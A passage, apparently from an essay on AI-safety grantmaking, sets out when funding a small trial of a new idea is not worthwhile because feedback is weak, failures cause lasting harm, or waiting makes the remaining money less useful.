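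The argument for trials fails if the funder gets no useful feedback. In the example, the trial has to be right at least 66% of the time to be worth its cost. At 60%, even a favourable result would leave the new idea looking worse than the established programme, so the result wouldn't change the funder's choice. A trial of a new interpretability method can show within months whether the method finds known faults in a model, but it provides much less evidence about whether the method would prevent a catastrophe. Some interventions, such as treaties, can't be tried on a small scale first.

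It also fails if the first grant can do lasting harm. A publicity campaign that turns legislators against AI safety, or a paper that describes a dangerous technique, continues to have an effect after the funding ends. If the new idea does 15 units of permanent harm when it fails, the expected loss is 12 units, slightly more than the 11.6 that a perfect trial adds.

Finally, waiting for a trial's results can make the remaining money less useful. If the funder holds back the other $9 million until the results arrive, and the delay reduces what that money can achieve by more than about 29%, funding the established programme at once is better. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and expand, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years should therefore favour trials that produce results within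 months, or fund the established programme while the trial runs and accept that less money will be left to expand the new idea.
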